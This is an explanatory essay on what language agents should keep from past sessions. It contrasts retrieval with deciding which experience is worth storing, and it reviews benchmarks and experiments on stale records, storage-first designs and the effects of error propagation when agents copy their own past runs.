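# What a language agent should keep from experience: memory utility and memory management

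## Two questions about an agent's memory: how to retrieve it and what deserves to be kept

A language agent is an AI system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or gives up. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, assembles the text that the model reads at each step (the prompt), and keeps the files. Agent memory is whatever the harness carries over from earlier tasks to affect later ones. Much of the research on agent memory is about how to find the right piece of a large stored record and fit it into the prompt. A smaller part is about which pieces are worth keeping and what the agent should do differently because of them.

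### Why each session starts with nothing

A model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which do not change when the model runs. Any other information the model uses, including results from an hour earlier, must be in the prompt. The harness normally discards the prompt when a session ends, so the next session starts with the same weights and no record of the previous one.

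An agent that keeps no memory between sessions is easier to check. To judge whether it will behave well, a designer has to inspect only the current prompt and tool calls, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting records. But such an agent also repeats work and mistakes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, another survey, describes a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the same codebase every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

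An agent has to choose what to keep and retrieve because its whole history often won't fit in a prompt. A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one call, and this limit is its context window. The task, the files under discussion and the tool output all take up space in the window, and what remains for material from the past is the context budget. The engineer Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens fills up on a long job, and that the model's performance starts to decline well before the window is full. Du cites findings that models recall information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near either end. Summarising the history frees some space, but each round tends to drop rare details, such as a single warning on the first day never to call the production database directly.

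So the harness stores past experience outside the context window and retrieves a little at a time. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions.

### The memory cycle

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's billing software, and a test of an invoice's due date fails. On Monday the agent rewrites the date function twice, but the test still fails. Then it notices that the machine's clock is set to a different time zone from the one the test requires. It sets the correct time zone before running the tests, and the test passes. On Thursday, in a new session, the same test fails.

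For Monday's run to be useful on Thursday, the harness first has to record each command, edit and error message. Then a fixed rule, the agent itself or a second model that reads the log afterwards has to decide what to write into memory, which could be the whole log, one sentence about the time zone, or nothing. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes why this is difficult: Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. On Monday, nobody knows that the test will fail again.

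Next the harness stores the record. Plain text files will do, but a common design also uses a separate model to turn each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On Thursday the harness embeds the new error message the same way, compares the result with the stored embeddings and retrieves the closest few records. It adds as many of these to the prompt as the context budget allows, and the agent reads them before it acts.

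Similarity is a rough guide to usefulness. The records of Monday's two failed rewrites contain the exact error message that appears on Thursday, so they may well rank above the note about the time zone, which might not contain it. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, while the search returns whatever sentence most resembles the question. A record that reaches the prompt can still have no effect, since agents sometimes ignore retrieved records or use them inconsistently.

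Thursday's run is then added to the record too, which makes the process a cycle. If Monday's note had wrongly identified the date function as the cause, Thursday's agent might rewrite the function again, and its log would look like further support for the note. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps afterwards. Ding and colleagues therefore make validation, a check on a new record before it can influence anything, a separate step in their version of the cycle. Their ten steps are observe, write, validate, organize, retrieve and act, followed by update, forget, audit and roll back once the outcome of the action is known.

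### What an agent can store, and how it takes effect

Both surveys classify memories using terms from psychology. Episodic memory holds records of events, such as the log of Monday's session. Semantic memory holds facts without a record of when or how the agent learned them, such as the fact that the test machine runs on a different time zone. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as a script that sets the time zone and then runs the tests.

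Getting from the first kind to the others takes a good deal of judgement. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, and the three events support a general fact about the user's preference. The invoice test is a single event, and whether one is enough depends on things that may not be in the log, such as whether a colleague restarted the server a minute before the test passed. According to Du, most current systems handle this step with rules that a developer wrote in advance or with a model that summarises at intervals, and both are hard to check.

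Stored experience can then change what an agent does in four ways.

- Retrieved text. The harness adds a note to the prompt for one task, and the model weighs it along with everything else there.
- Worked examples. The harness adds a whole past run for the model to imitate. In a simple version that He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, used for comparison, the harness finds the past tasks whose descriptions most resemble the new one and copies those runs into the prompt.
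- Standing instructions. A rule goes into the text that the model reads at the start of every task. No search can miss it, but a wrong rule also reaches every task.
- Changed weights. Developers train the model further on past runs, so that the experience takes up no space in the prompt.

Changing the weights is expensive to repeat for each new fact, and after training nobody can easily find a particular fact in the weights or remove it. Du gives these as the reasons most deployed agents rely on external stores that people can inspect. Anthropic leaves changed weights out of its definition of agent memory altogether, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the company's research. The definition covers knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps across sessions. It also excludes what Claude picks up within a single conversation and the summaries that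 let it continue one conversation in a new window.

### Access and trust

In *Compiled Memory* (March 2026), James Rhodes and George Kang of AlphaBitCore call the two questions "memory management" and "memory utility". Memory management is the problem of retrieving more information, and moving it in and out of the context window, within a context budget. Memory utility is the problem of what experience is worth keeping and how it should change the agent's behaviour. Rhodes and Kang argue that solving the first problem does not solve the second. An agent can have access to more of its past without knowing which patterns it can trust enough to act on, which failures mark the limits of a task, or how to use any of this to work better, and the extra material may only add noise.

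The invoice test shows why. A perfect search would return accurate records of all three of Monday's attempts, including the two that failed. If the log states the outcomes clearly, the agent can probably tell which attempt worked. If the log breaks off early, or if the test passed on Monday for some unrelated reason, better search will not supply the missing evidence about whether the lesson holds.

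Rhodes and Kang propose their own system, Atlas, which writes checked lessons into an agent's standing instructions. They overstate part of the case for it when they call retrieval capacity "now largely a solved problem". That may be true if capacity means only how much a system can store and search. But Du, also writing in March 2026, concluded from recent benchmarks that agents routinely retrieve records that look plausible but are out of date or off topic, and that retrieval quality is now the main bottleneck. In October, He and colleagues found that several memory systems made evidence harder to find even when they preserved it, because they split it up, reworded it or mixed it with unrelated material. Whether or not retrieval is solved, it is a separate question from what deserves to be kept, because a system can fail to find a sound lesson it has stored or consistently retrieve a false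 one.

Rhodes and Kang have better support for their claim about where most of the effort has gone. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the parts of the cycle each one addresses. Retrieval appeared in 269, writing in 200 and validation in only 87, most of which addressed it indirectly by filtering search results. Only 27 discussed rolling back the effects of a bad record.

Other papers use these terms differently. Xiong and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment Rhodes and Kang cite, use "memory management" in their title to mean adding and deleting records. Du calls the middle of the cycle "manage" and includes in it merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and discarding entries. Under Rhodes and Kang's division, all of these belong largely to memory utility, because they determine which experience survives to influence later work. Du uses "utility" for one of five aims of a memory system,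 meaning whether memory improves the outcome of tasks. The two uses fit together well enough, because utility in Du's sense is how anyone would judge the choice of what to keep, which is what Rhodes and Kang mean by the word.

### The no-memory baseline

Researchers test whether a memory is worth having by comparing against a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent run on the same tasks with nothing carried over from the past. In *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), the baseline agent receives the current task, its observations and the history of its own actions on that task, but no external memory. The memory systems in the comparison use the same underlying agent, the same training and test split, and the same limit on how much they may retrieve.

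Without such a comparison, a high score is weak evidence that memory helped. The coding agent might fix the invoice test on Thursday with Monday's note in its prompt, but it might have fixed it just as fast by reading the configuration file. Lorica (2026) notes in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent can solve 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them. He recommends running an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks and comparing the two on accuracy, cost and the number of human interventions. Cost matters because a note that saves twenty minutes of searching is useful even if the agent would have solved the task without it.

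Memory may add little to the baseline for coding agents, because they can still read the code, its documentation and its tests. In *Agentics*, the software developer theahura (2026) reported that letting agents search saved session transcripts brought no gain on software tasks, provided the agents had other sources of context. This is one team's experience, without published figures, but the company had built a product around these transcripts and so had reason to hope for a gain.

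Memory can also make an agent perform worse than it would with none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a stream of tasks in which an agent could learn which way of using its tools worked for each type of task, and then reversed the right answers without notice. During the reversal, the agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9 percent of tasks. An agent that kept every record succeeded on 21.0 percent, about a third fewer. Keeping only the latest success for each type of task gave the same 21.0 percent, because the old entry stayed in place until a new success replaced it. A system that withdrew entries once fresh evidence contradicted them reached 95.0 percent. Scripted programs, rather than a live language model, chose the actions in these tests, so the figures show how stale records can do harm but not how often a real model would follow them.

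On other tasks, memory clearly helps. MemoryArena is a set of linked tasks in which later steps depend on what the agent learned in earlier sessions. Du reports that the completion rate fell from over 80 percent to roughly 45 percent when an agent that relied only on a long context window replaced one that actively managed its memory.

When a task is impossible without information from the past, almost any memory system will beat having no memory, so a second comparison is needed, with a plain search of the original records. He and colleagues ran eleven memory systems on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about earlier conversations. Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model, answered 9.0 percent of the questions correctly with no access to those conversations, and between 58.8 and 79.4 percent with the memory systems. With a plain search of the unaltered conversations, it answered 77.6 percent correctly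 after one round of searching and 81.4 percent after two. Only three of the memory systems beat the one-round search, and none beat the two-round search.

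## Keeping everything and searching it later: the case for storage-first designs and how they fail

In He and colleagues' comparison, a plain search of the unaltered conversations beat most of the memory systems that processed those conversations first. That result favours storage-first designs, which save as much as they can and search it when a task calls for it, so nobody has to predict what will be useful later.

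### The case for keeping everything

If a summary of Monday's session leaves out the machine's time zone, no later search can recover it. Adler and Zehavi (2026) conclude in *Storage Is Not Memory* that extracting facts at storage time is the wrong starting point for agent memory.

A computer, unlike a person, can also keep a complete history at fairly low cost, as Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) note in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. Their system, GrepMem, summarises old text to free space in the prompt but also saves every word in a plain text file. The agent searches the file with grep, a standard tool that finds exact patterns of characters, so the system needs no embeddings and no second model. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use each of five methods for handling an overfull context window. On the ContextBench benchmark, GrepMem was right 95 to 97 percent of the time,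 and no method that discarded text got above 21 percent. On another benchmark, BCP-Multi, it beat a method based on summaries by only 8.8 points. The advantage presumably depends on how often a question requires a detail that a summary would drop.

Workloft, a company that runs a group of agents, found the same kind of loss in its own records. In *Raw RAG beat our memory system on fact recall*, Alfred and Bob (2026) asked 40 fill-in-the-blank questions about 204 session summaries. A plain search returned the missing fact in its top five results 97.5 percent of the time. The company's memory system, which had condensed the same documents into a network of facts, scored 60 percent. In 11 of its 16 misses, nothing the system returned contained the fact. The test was small, and it favored plain search because each question was a sentence from the documents with one distinctive term removed.

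A complete log also helps when something goes wrong. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system in which the event log is the authoritative record and everything else is computed from it. A developer can replay a run exactly, start a new branch from any point in it, or trace a result back to the model call that produced it. If the note about the time zone turns out to be wrong, the log still shows what happened on Monday.

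### MemGPT and Mem0

MemGPT, released in 2023 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed its method from operating systems. When a computer runs short of fast memory, it moves blocks of data called pages to disk and brings them back when a program needs them. MemGPT treats the prompt as the fast memory and an external archive as the disk. A small block of text with facts such as the agent's identity and current purpose stays in the prompt permanently, and another part of the prompt holds the most recent messages. In designs of this type, according to timkellogg.me's *Layers of Memory, Layers of Compression* (2025), older messages overflow into the archive as new ones arrive, and the agent queries the archive to bring matching snippets back into its prompt.

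In 2023 many models could read only a few thousand tokens at once, and paging let them work with far longer histories. Paging is memory management in Rhodes and Kang's sense. The model can edit its permanent block and choose when to search, but paging itself does not check whether a stored statement is true or worth following.

Mem0, a widely used commercial system, stores separate facts, whereas MemGPT stores messages. After each exchange, a language model extracts short standalone statements, such as a user's job or preferred programming language. The harness stores an embedding of each statement. When a new request arrives, it ranks the statements and inserts the best matches into the prompt. Mem0's current version ranks them by a combination of similarity of meaning, shared keywords, and mentions of the same people, projects or tools. The company says this uses under 7,000 tokens per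 query, compared with more than 25,000 for supplying the whole history.

Mem0 used to revise stored facts but now only adds to them. If a user changes jobs, it stores the new employer alongside the old one. The company reasons that a person's history is a timeline, and that an old fact can still matter after it stops being current. Mem0 keeps statements rather than transcripts, but it never deletes a statement just because a later one contradicts it.

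### Hatchery's event log

Hatchery, a company that builds software for agents, takes the argument for raw records further. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, describes an agent that has direct access to a log of its own past events and can query it with text searches or SQL, the standard database language. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods such as search and learning beat systems built on human knowledge of a field.

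Unlike a similarity search, a database query can select records by time and outcome. On Thursday, the billing agent could list every past run of the invoice test in order of time, find the last failure and the first success, and read the commands in between. It would find the change of time zone even if the record of that change looked nothing like Thursday's error message.

*Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* (Inhar, 2026) argues that compression is unavoidable because a model can't use a store of unbounded size when it has to act. Kumar accepts that compression has to happen but would delay it until the question is known. Mem0 drops the original wording when it saves a fact, whereas Hatchery's agent reads the original events and extracts what the present task needs. Kumar also proposes several levels of summaries above a log that never changes, so that anyone can rebuild a bad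 summary from the original.

Kumar reports that this agent matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that the results improved with more capable models. For strong models, adding "dreaming", an offline process that reviews and reorganises memory between sessions, brought no gain over the logs alone. Anthropic's offline review (covered in a later section) is one such process. These results come from Hatchery, a company writing about its own design. The major memory benchmarks also consist mostly of questions about the past, so a log that contains every answer is hard to improve on. The result is weaker evidence on whether a reviewed lesson would help an agent do a new job.

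Other researchers' results support parts of Hatchery's approach. Subbiah (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with similarity search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, using Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and a purpose-built harness. Grep generally gave more accurate answers. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems with an agent that managed its own plain text files, across five kinds of task. That agent ranked best overall, but it also chose what to write in its files, so its success supports giving the agent control and not necessarily keeping everything.

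Deferring compression also makes an agent repeat work. If the invoice test fails every month, Hatchery's agent has to work out the cause from the log each time. With a correct one-line note, it would know the cause immediately.

### When more text makes the answer worse

An agent that searches a large store will usually get some passages it doesn't need, and these can distract it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using a list of 455 numbered statements and 100 questions about them. For 26 of the questions, the list contained one relevant statement and nothing that contradicted it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered all 26 correctly when the search returned about four statements. When the search returned about 34, including the relevant one, the model answered 23 correctly (88.5 percent), so the unrelated text did some harm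 here but not much.

The search company Chroma tested eighteen models for its 2025 report *Context Rot*, and all of them got worse as the input grew. According to MongoDB, which sells databases for agents, Chroma also found that models with an advertised window of 200,000 tokens became unreliable well before that limit, and that performance tended to hold steady and then drop suddenly. A designer who watches for a gradual decline may get little warning.

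Longer inputs normally contain more distractions, so it is hard to tell from a test like Chroma's whether the distractions or the length hurt performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. (The survey is by a different Du.) They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge that models could already solve, and split each into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, where models find it most easily, the question at the end, and thousands of tokens of unrelated essays in between. They also asked each model, separately, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to test whether it could still find them.

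Researchers padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems with essays, stretching them to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of the problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions. Performance also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space. It fell by a similar amount when they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between evidence and question changed. Moving the evidence right next to the question didn't solve the problem either. Across five models and several tasks, the losses ranged from 13.9 to 85 percent.

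The models differed widely, though. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice problems and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues found a partial remedy: have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4 percent. An agent that searches a log and extracts a few lines before it acts does much the same thing.

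All of these models are now old, and at least one newer model copes much better with long inputs. The questions in EverMemBench are about a history of roughly a million tokens. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash did better with the entire history in its prompt than with any of the memory systems tested. The published systems trailed by 13 to 20 points, and the paper's own system, a simple search called BRIDGE, trailed by 7.1. For this model, missing something relevant was evidently worse than reading a great deal that was irrelevant. The extra length may still have hurt, because a perfect selection of passages might have scored higher. Including the entire history also takes roughly a million tokens per question, while BRIDGE needs 5,000 to 7,000.

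### Similar passages and useful passages

A similarity search can also return passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, as in Du's crash log example. Keyword search can correct some of these errors, but Couchbase, another database company, found that it introduces others. Its engineers reordered the top results of a similarity search by keyword. With 100 candidates, this did worse than no reordering because it promoted irrelevant memories that shared words with the question.

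Similarity is probably a worse guide to usefulness for tasks than for questions. A past run on a different program may contain the right plan, even when a run on the same program may have made no progress. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to judge usefulness from results. The system retrieves a set of memories, then sets how much space, if any, each one gets in the model's input. The training signal is whether the model then answers correctly or, in the simulated household ALFWorld, chooses the same action as an expert. The system learned to give more space to memories with useful evidence or a reusable plan, even when other memories were more similar to the task.

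With two small Qwen models, ElasticMem completed 66.3 and 27.2 percent more of the household tasks, in relative terms, than the best competing method. Some of the older methods scored very low; MemoryBank succeeded on only 8 percent of tasks with the smaller model. The training also changed the model that carries out the task, so the gains can't all be attributed to better selection of memories.

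An agent can also find useful passages by reasoning about its search, as Hatchery's does. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Oldridge, 2026) compared a single similarity search with an agent that could search repeatedly using the same embeddings. The agent's ten best results scored 8.7 points higher on a standard measure of ranking quality. It also took 107 seconds per query on average, compared with less than one second for the single search, and read about 764,000 tokens. Oldridge tested document search, not agent memory, but a storage-first design that relies on the agent to search well will also need more time and tokens.

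Some failures have a simpler cause. Lorica describes a harness that picked its memories before it saw the task, and so showed the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. The later discussion of returning puzzles covers this case.

### Old facts that compete with new ones

In the TEPA experiment, an agent that kept every record did worse than one with no memory, and this result has become a popular argument against keeping everything. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, quotes the two scores, 0.21 and 0.31, as the result "once facts changed". The experiment's design limits what can be concluded from those scores.

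Zhou and colleagues generated 50 random streams of 160 tasks, each split into four phases of 40. The right way to use the tools stayed the same in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed in the third and changed back in the fourth. Both scores come only from the third phase, and the agent that kept everything did well in the first two. As the previous section explained, a fixed program chose the actions, not a language model.

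Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for when keeping everything is worse than keeping nothing, which is when ξη > *b*. Here ξ is the probability that a search returns an outdated record, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* is the benefit, compared with no memory, of the retrieved records that are still correct. After a complete reversal, almost nothing in the store is still correct, so *b* is close to zero and even a modest chance of following an old record is enough to do harm. In ordinary use, *b* may be large enough to make the same store well worth having.

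Poikarayil and colleagues came close to measuring η for a real model, which the scripted test can't do. The statements in their list were numbered from oldest to newest, and for 74 of the questions a newer statement contradicted an older one. They gave the model the current fact and three unrelated statements, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact and asked again. They explicitly told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

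Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74 correct answers to 33, and Qwen3-14B, a larger and later model, fell from 74 to 65. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer. So η was about 55 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 12 percent for Qwen3-14B, even though the models could see the current fact and were told which one to believe. The models' training may explain some of these errors, because the outdated facts were often true in the real world and the current ones invented. In one example, Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* according to the old statement, and Thomas Kyd wrote it according to the new one.

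Retrieving more text made answers less accurate. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the context budget from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy over all 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 percent, even though the current fact was always among the results.

Zhou and colleagues ran further tests. In some of them, a recent language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered questions from a similar list of facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or successful tasks. TEPA is their system, which withdraws a record once new evidence contradicts it.

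| Test | Keep everything | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tool use, after the reversal | 21.0 | 30.9 | 95.0 |
| The same with real files, after the reversal | 20.3 | 29.8 | 95.0 |
| Scripted user preferences, after the reversal | 13.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek, single facts, short history | 58.3 | – | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek, linked facts, short history | 8.0 | – | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek, single facts, longest history | 35.0 | – | 0.0 |

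In the first DeepSeek result, old facts misled a recent model too. A much simpler method, overwriting the old fact with the new one, also scored 89.0 percent. In the preference test, the agent with no memory did nearly as well as TEPA because it relied on the user's latest feedback, and over all four phases the two were statistically indistinguishable. In the last two rows, keeping everything beat withdrawing old records. Each of these two tests used between 20 and 100 questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of combining facts and of finding the right ones in a very long history.

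TEPA also depends on recognising when two records are about the same thing. This is easy in the scripted test, where each record is labelled with its task type. When the researchers corrupted 20 percent of the labels, success after the reversal fell from 95.0 to 77.7 percent. Notes written in ordinary language have no such labels. In *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval*, melodykoh describes an agent that paused a set of background jobs and recorded this in one file, while three other files still listed the jobs as running. The agent later read these notes and reported the jobs as broken.

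A storage-first designer can reply that a complete, dated log contains all the information needed to tell old from new, and that the problem is how the harness presents it. Some evidence supports this. BRIDGE presents retrieved passages in chronological order, and when Liu and colleagues removed that ordering, its score on questions about updated facts fell by 7.7 points. Mem0 has instead tried lowering the ranking of facts that no one has used recently. The company concedes that this doesn't fully deal with facts that are highly relevant but wrong, such as a former employer, and leaves that case to application developers.

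### Is retrieval "largely a solved problem"?

Like Rhodes and Kang, Bronsdon thinks the hard part is elsewhere, and considers getting memories into AI systems "mostly solved" but keeping them true unsolved. Mem0 reports high scores on the two best-known tests of memory for long conversations, 92.5 on LoCoMo and 94.4 on LongMemEval. melodykoh puts the best systems at about 99 percent "in tests" and 85 percent "in production", and argues that one error in every seven tries is too many to call the problem solved. According to melodykoh's footnote, however, both figures come from a benchmark, so neither measures how often memory works for customers. The 99 percent is the score of one company's experimental system, and the 85 percent is typical of systems on sale.

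Scores drop as the store grows. On BEAM, a harder benchmark, Mem0 reports 64.1 with a history of one million tokens and 48.6 with ten million, where the store holds many similar facts and only some fit in the prompt. Questions that require combining several facts, some of them outdated, are harder still. *Knowing the Store* (2026) reports that no memory system scored above 7 percent on one set of these, while the best model with a long context window reached 28 percent. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) treats the search and use of agent memory as an open research field.

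It is also hard to tell how much of a high score comes from retrieval. In *Agent memory benchmarks are baked*, written for the database company SurrealDB about its own results, Hitchcock (2026) explains that a score also depends on the answering model, the judging model, the prompts and the scoring rule. Subbiah found that scores on the same conversations depended strongly on the harness. Letta (2025), the company of MemGPT's creators, disputed the scores Mem0 published for MemGPT on LoCoMo. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) points out that many benchmarks are small compared with modern context windows, so a model could read the whole history.

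Finding one clearly stated fact in a moderately sized store is "close to solved", in Rhodes and Kang's phrase. That description doesn't hold for very large stores, facts that change, or answers that depend on several records.

### From answering questions to doing new work

Nearly all of these scores come from questions about the past. But a user of the billing agent asks for a fix on Thursday without mentioning what fixed the invoice test on Monday, and the agent has to realise that Monday's experience applies.

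Liu and colleagues tested this directly. In one scenario, a user mentions in passing, during a review of an unrelated incident, that every public part of a web service must limit how many requests it accepts. Several sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset feature without mentioning the rule. The agent passes only if the feature it writes limits requests. Other scenarios involve a banned programming technique that is the obvious solution, or a coding style that the user has shown in several examples but never described. The study used five kinds of test with 20 scenarios each, and a model from a different company graded the work.

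BRIDGE had matched or come close to the best published systems on three question-answering benchmarks, which suggested that their extra complexity added little. But on the new tests, LangMem, which extracts individual facts, was better at applying rules. BRIDGE, which keeps summaries of whole exchanges along with some of the original text, was better at following patterns, because a list of facts loses the form of an example.

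BRIDGE's failures with rules came after retrieval. It retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios that Liu and colleagues checked, but the model often ignored it, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply remembered conventions when the request didn't mention them. Presenting the retrieved rule more prominently closed most of the gap with LangMem, without changing what the system stored or retrieved. STALE, a benchmark of outdated memories, has produced a similar result. melodykoh reports that one frontier model noticed 92 percent of outdated facts when asked about them directly, but only 30 percent when the question presupposed the old fact.

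Conversations also differ from the records of agents at work. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues observe in *AMA-Bench* that an agent's history is full of code, database output and web pages, and that each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. A command may have worked only because of the three commands before it, so a search that returns that command alone can give the agent an accurate record of something that won't work now. Mem0's *Top 5 AI Agent Memory Papers from ICML 2026* acknowledges that agents which seem to have solved the dialogue benchmarks fail on MemoryArena's linked tasks, even though the company advertises its own scores on those benchmarks.

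theahura's company, which found no gain on software tasks from letting agents search past transcripts, also tried processing the transcripts automatically to improve what its agents were told. That didn't help much either, unless a person was involved.

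## Adding and deleting past runs: an experiment on agents that copy their own history

In most of the tests so far, researchers prepared the history before the agent used it. A working agent writes its own history, including its mistakes, and later uses it as guidance. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran three such agents through long series of tasks and varied the rules for adding and deleting records. The paper first came out in May 2025, and a revision followed in October. The version published in July 2026 has a fourth agent and somewhat different scores.

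### Three agents and four rules for adding runs

EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code that searches a database. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. The CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks the most likely type of attack from a list of 34. All three ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

All three agents get similar past runs as worked examples. The hospital agent gets four, the intrusion agent three and the driving agent one. Each record is a whole run, made up of a task and the agent's output, with no summary or lessons added. Each store starts with only correct runs, and the hospital agent's store starts with 100. When an agent finishes a task, one of four rules determines whether the new run is saved.

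- Add nothing. The agent keeps using the correct runs it started with.
- Add everything.
- Add the runs that a language model approves. For driving, the model answers yes or no to whether the path heads roughly towards the goal, stays on the road and avoids collisions. For the hospital agent, approval is only the agent's own closing message that the task is done.
- Add the runs that match the true answer. A driving run counts as a match if the planned path stays close enough, on average, to the one a human driver took.

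The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right in the 2025 version.

| Rule for adding | Hospital records | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| Runs a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| Runs that match the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 |

Agents that stored every run did worse than agents that added none. The agents that added none still had their starting examples, so the experiment doesn't show how these agents would do with no memory at all.

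The sizes of the stores show roughly how bad the hospital agent's filter was. Under the strictest rule, its store grew from 100 records to 1,012. If those 912 correct runs were 38.9 percent of the total, the agent did about 2,350 tasks. The store that relied on the model's approval reached 1,881 records, so the model approved about three-quarters of its runs. Fewer than a third of all its runs were right, so more than half of those it added must have been wrong. Even this filter raised the score from 13.0 to 31.4, perhaps because it kept out the runs that the agent had given up on.

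With the driving agent, the two selective rules produced stores of nearly the same size (1,161 and 1,178 records), but the scores were 14 points apart.

### Similar tasks bring similar outputs

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the output in that record. For the hospital agent, they measured the similarity of questions by comparing embeddings, and the similarity of outputs with a program that detects plagiarism in code. The two measures rose together.

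A correlation like this doesn't prove that the agent is copying, because similar tasks usually need similar answers. Two other tests are more convincing. In one, the driving agent received examples from the same past tasks, but the researchers replaced the agent's stored paths with the human driver's. A gap in performance appeared immediately. In the other, they added random errors to the agent's starting examples and didn't let it add new ones. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Both tests changed only the stored outputs, not the tasks, so the agent must have been using those outputs.

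Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese research workshop, discusses the published version and points out that the correlation was weakest for agents with a fixed store. These agents often had no close match to copy and had to reason for themselves. The correlation was stronger when a language model judged which runs to save than when the runs were checked against the true answer. Ida suspects a loop in which the model approves the kind of run it is biased toward, the agent imitates that run, and the model approves the imitation.

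### One wrong record and three later tasks

Suppose someone asks the hospital agent how many patients came in with pneumonia last year. The agent's code counts admissions instead of patients. Two people came in twice, so the answer is too high by two, and the harness saves the run anyway.

The next question is about heart failure. Its wording is almost identical to the pneumonia question's, so the harness retrieves the pneumonia run, and the agent changes the diagnosis and reuses the code. The answer is again too high, and the harness saves that run too.

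Then someone asks about asthma. Now two of the four examples in the prompt count admissions, and the agent does the same. No patient was admitted twice, so the answer happens to be right. A judge that compared it with the true answer would approve it, even though the method is wrong.

By the time a question about diabetes arrives, three of the four examples use the wrong method, and one of those three led to a correct answer. The agent's repeated mistake now looks like further evidence for the method, as with a wrong note about the invoice test.

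Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They measured it on the driving agent by comparing each rule with an error-free version, in which the human's path replaced the agent's in every retrieved example. When the agent saved every run, or every run a language model approved, it fell further behind the error-free version as the tasks went on. When it saved only runs that matched the true answer, it started behind, gradually caught up, and moved ahead after roughly 2,000 tasks.

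The human paths used as correct examples show only one reasonable way to drive, and Ida suggests that the best of the agent's own paths may have been more useful. The fourth agent in the published version predicts the output of a hidden mathematical function, where the true answer is exact, and its own runs never overtook the error-free ones.

A correct record can also cause problems. Suppose the agent has correctly answered a question about the number of pneumonia *admissions*. A later question about the number of pneumonia *patients* looks nearly the same, so the harness retrieves that run, but its code answers a different question. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. They found signs of it in the records that one of their deletion rules removed from the hospital agent's store. Those records had been retrieved for tasks about as similar to them as usual, but the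 agent's outputs were much less similar to the stored ones. The agent was getting examples it couldn't follow and had to rely on its own reasoning.

Ida objects that the experiments don't separate bad retrieval from bad use of what the agent retrieved. A better search, which the study didn't test, might distinguish patients from admissions and avoid the problem without deleting anything.

### Deleting by use and by usefulness

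The simplest deletion rule removes records that the agent hardly uses. Let *f*(*t*) be the number of times the harness has retrieved a record by time *t*, and let *t*′ be the time of the previous check. The harness deletes the record if

*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t*′) ≤ α

For the hospital agent, the checks came every 200 tasks and α was 0, so a record had to be retrieved at least once between checks to survive. Each task retrieves only a few records, which limits how many can survive.

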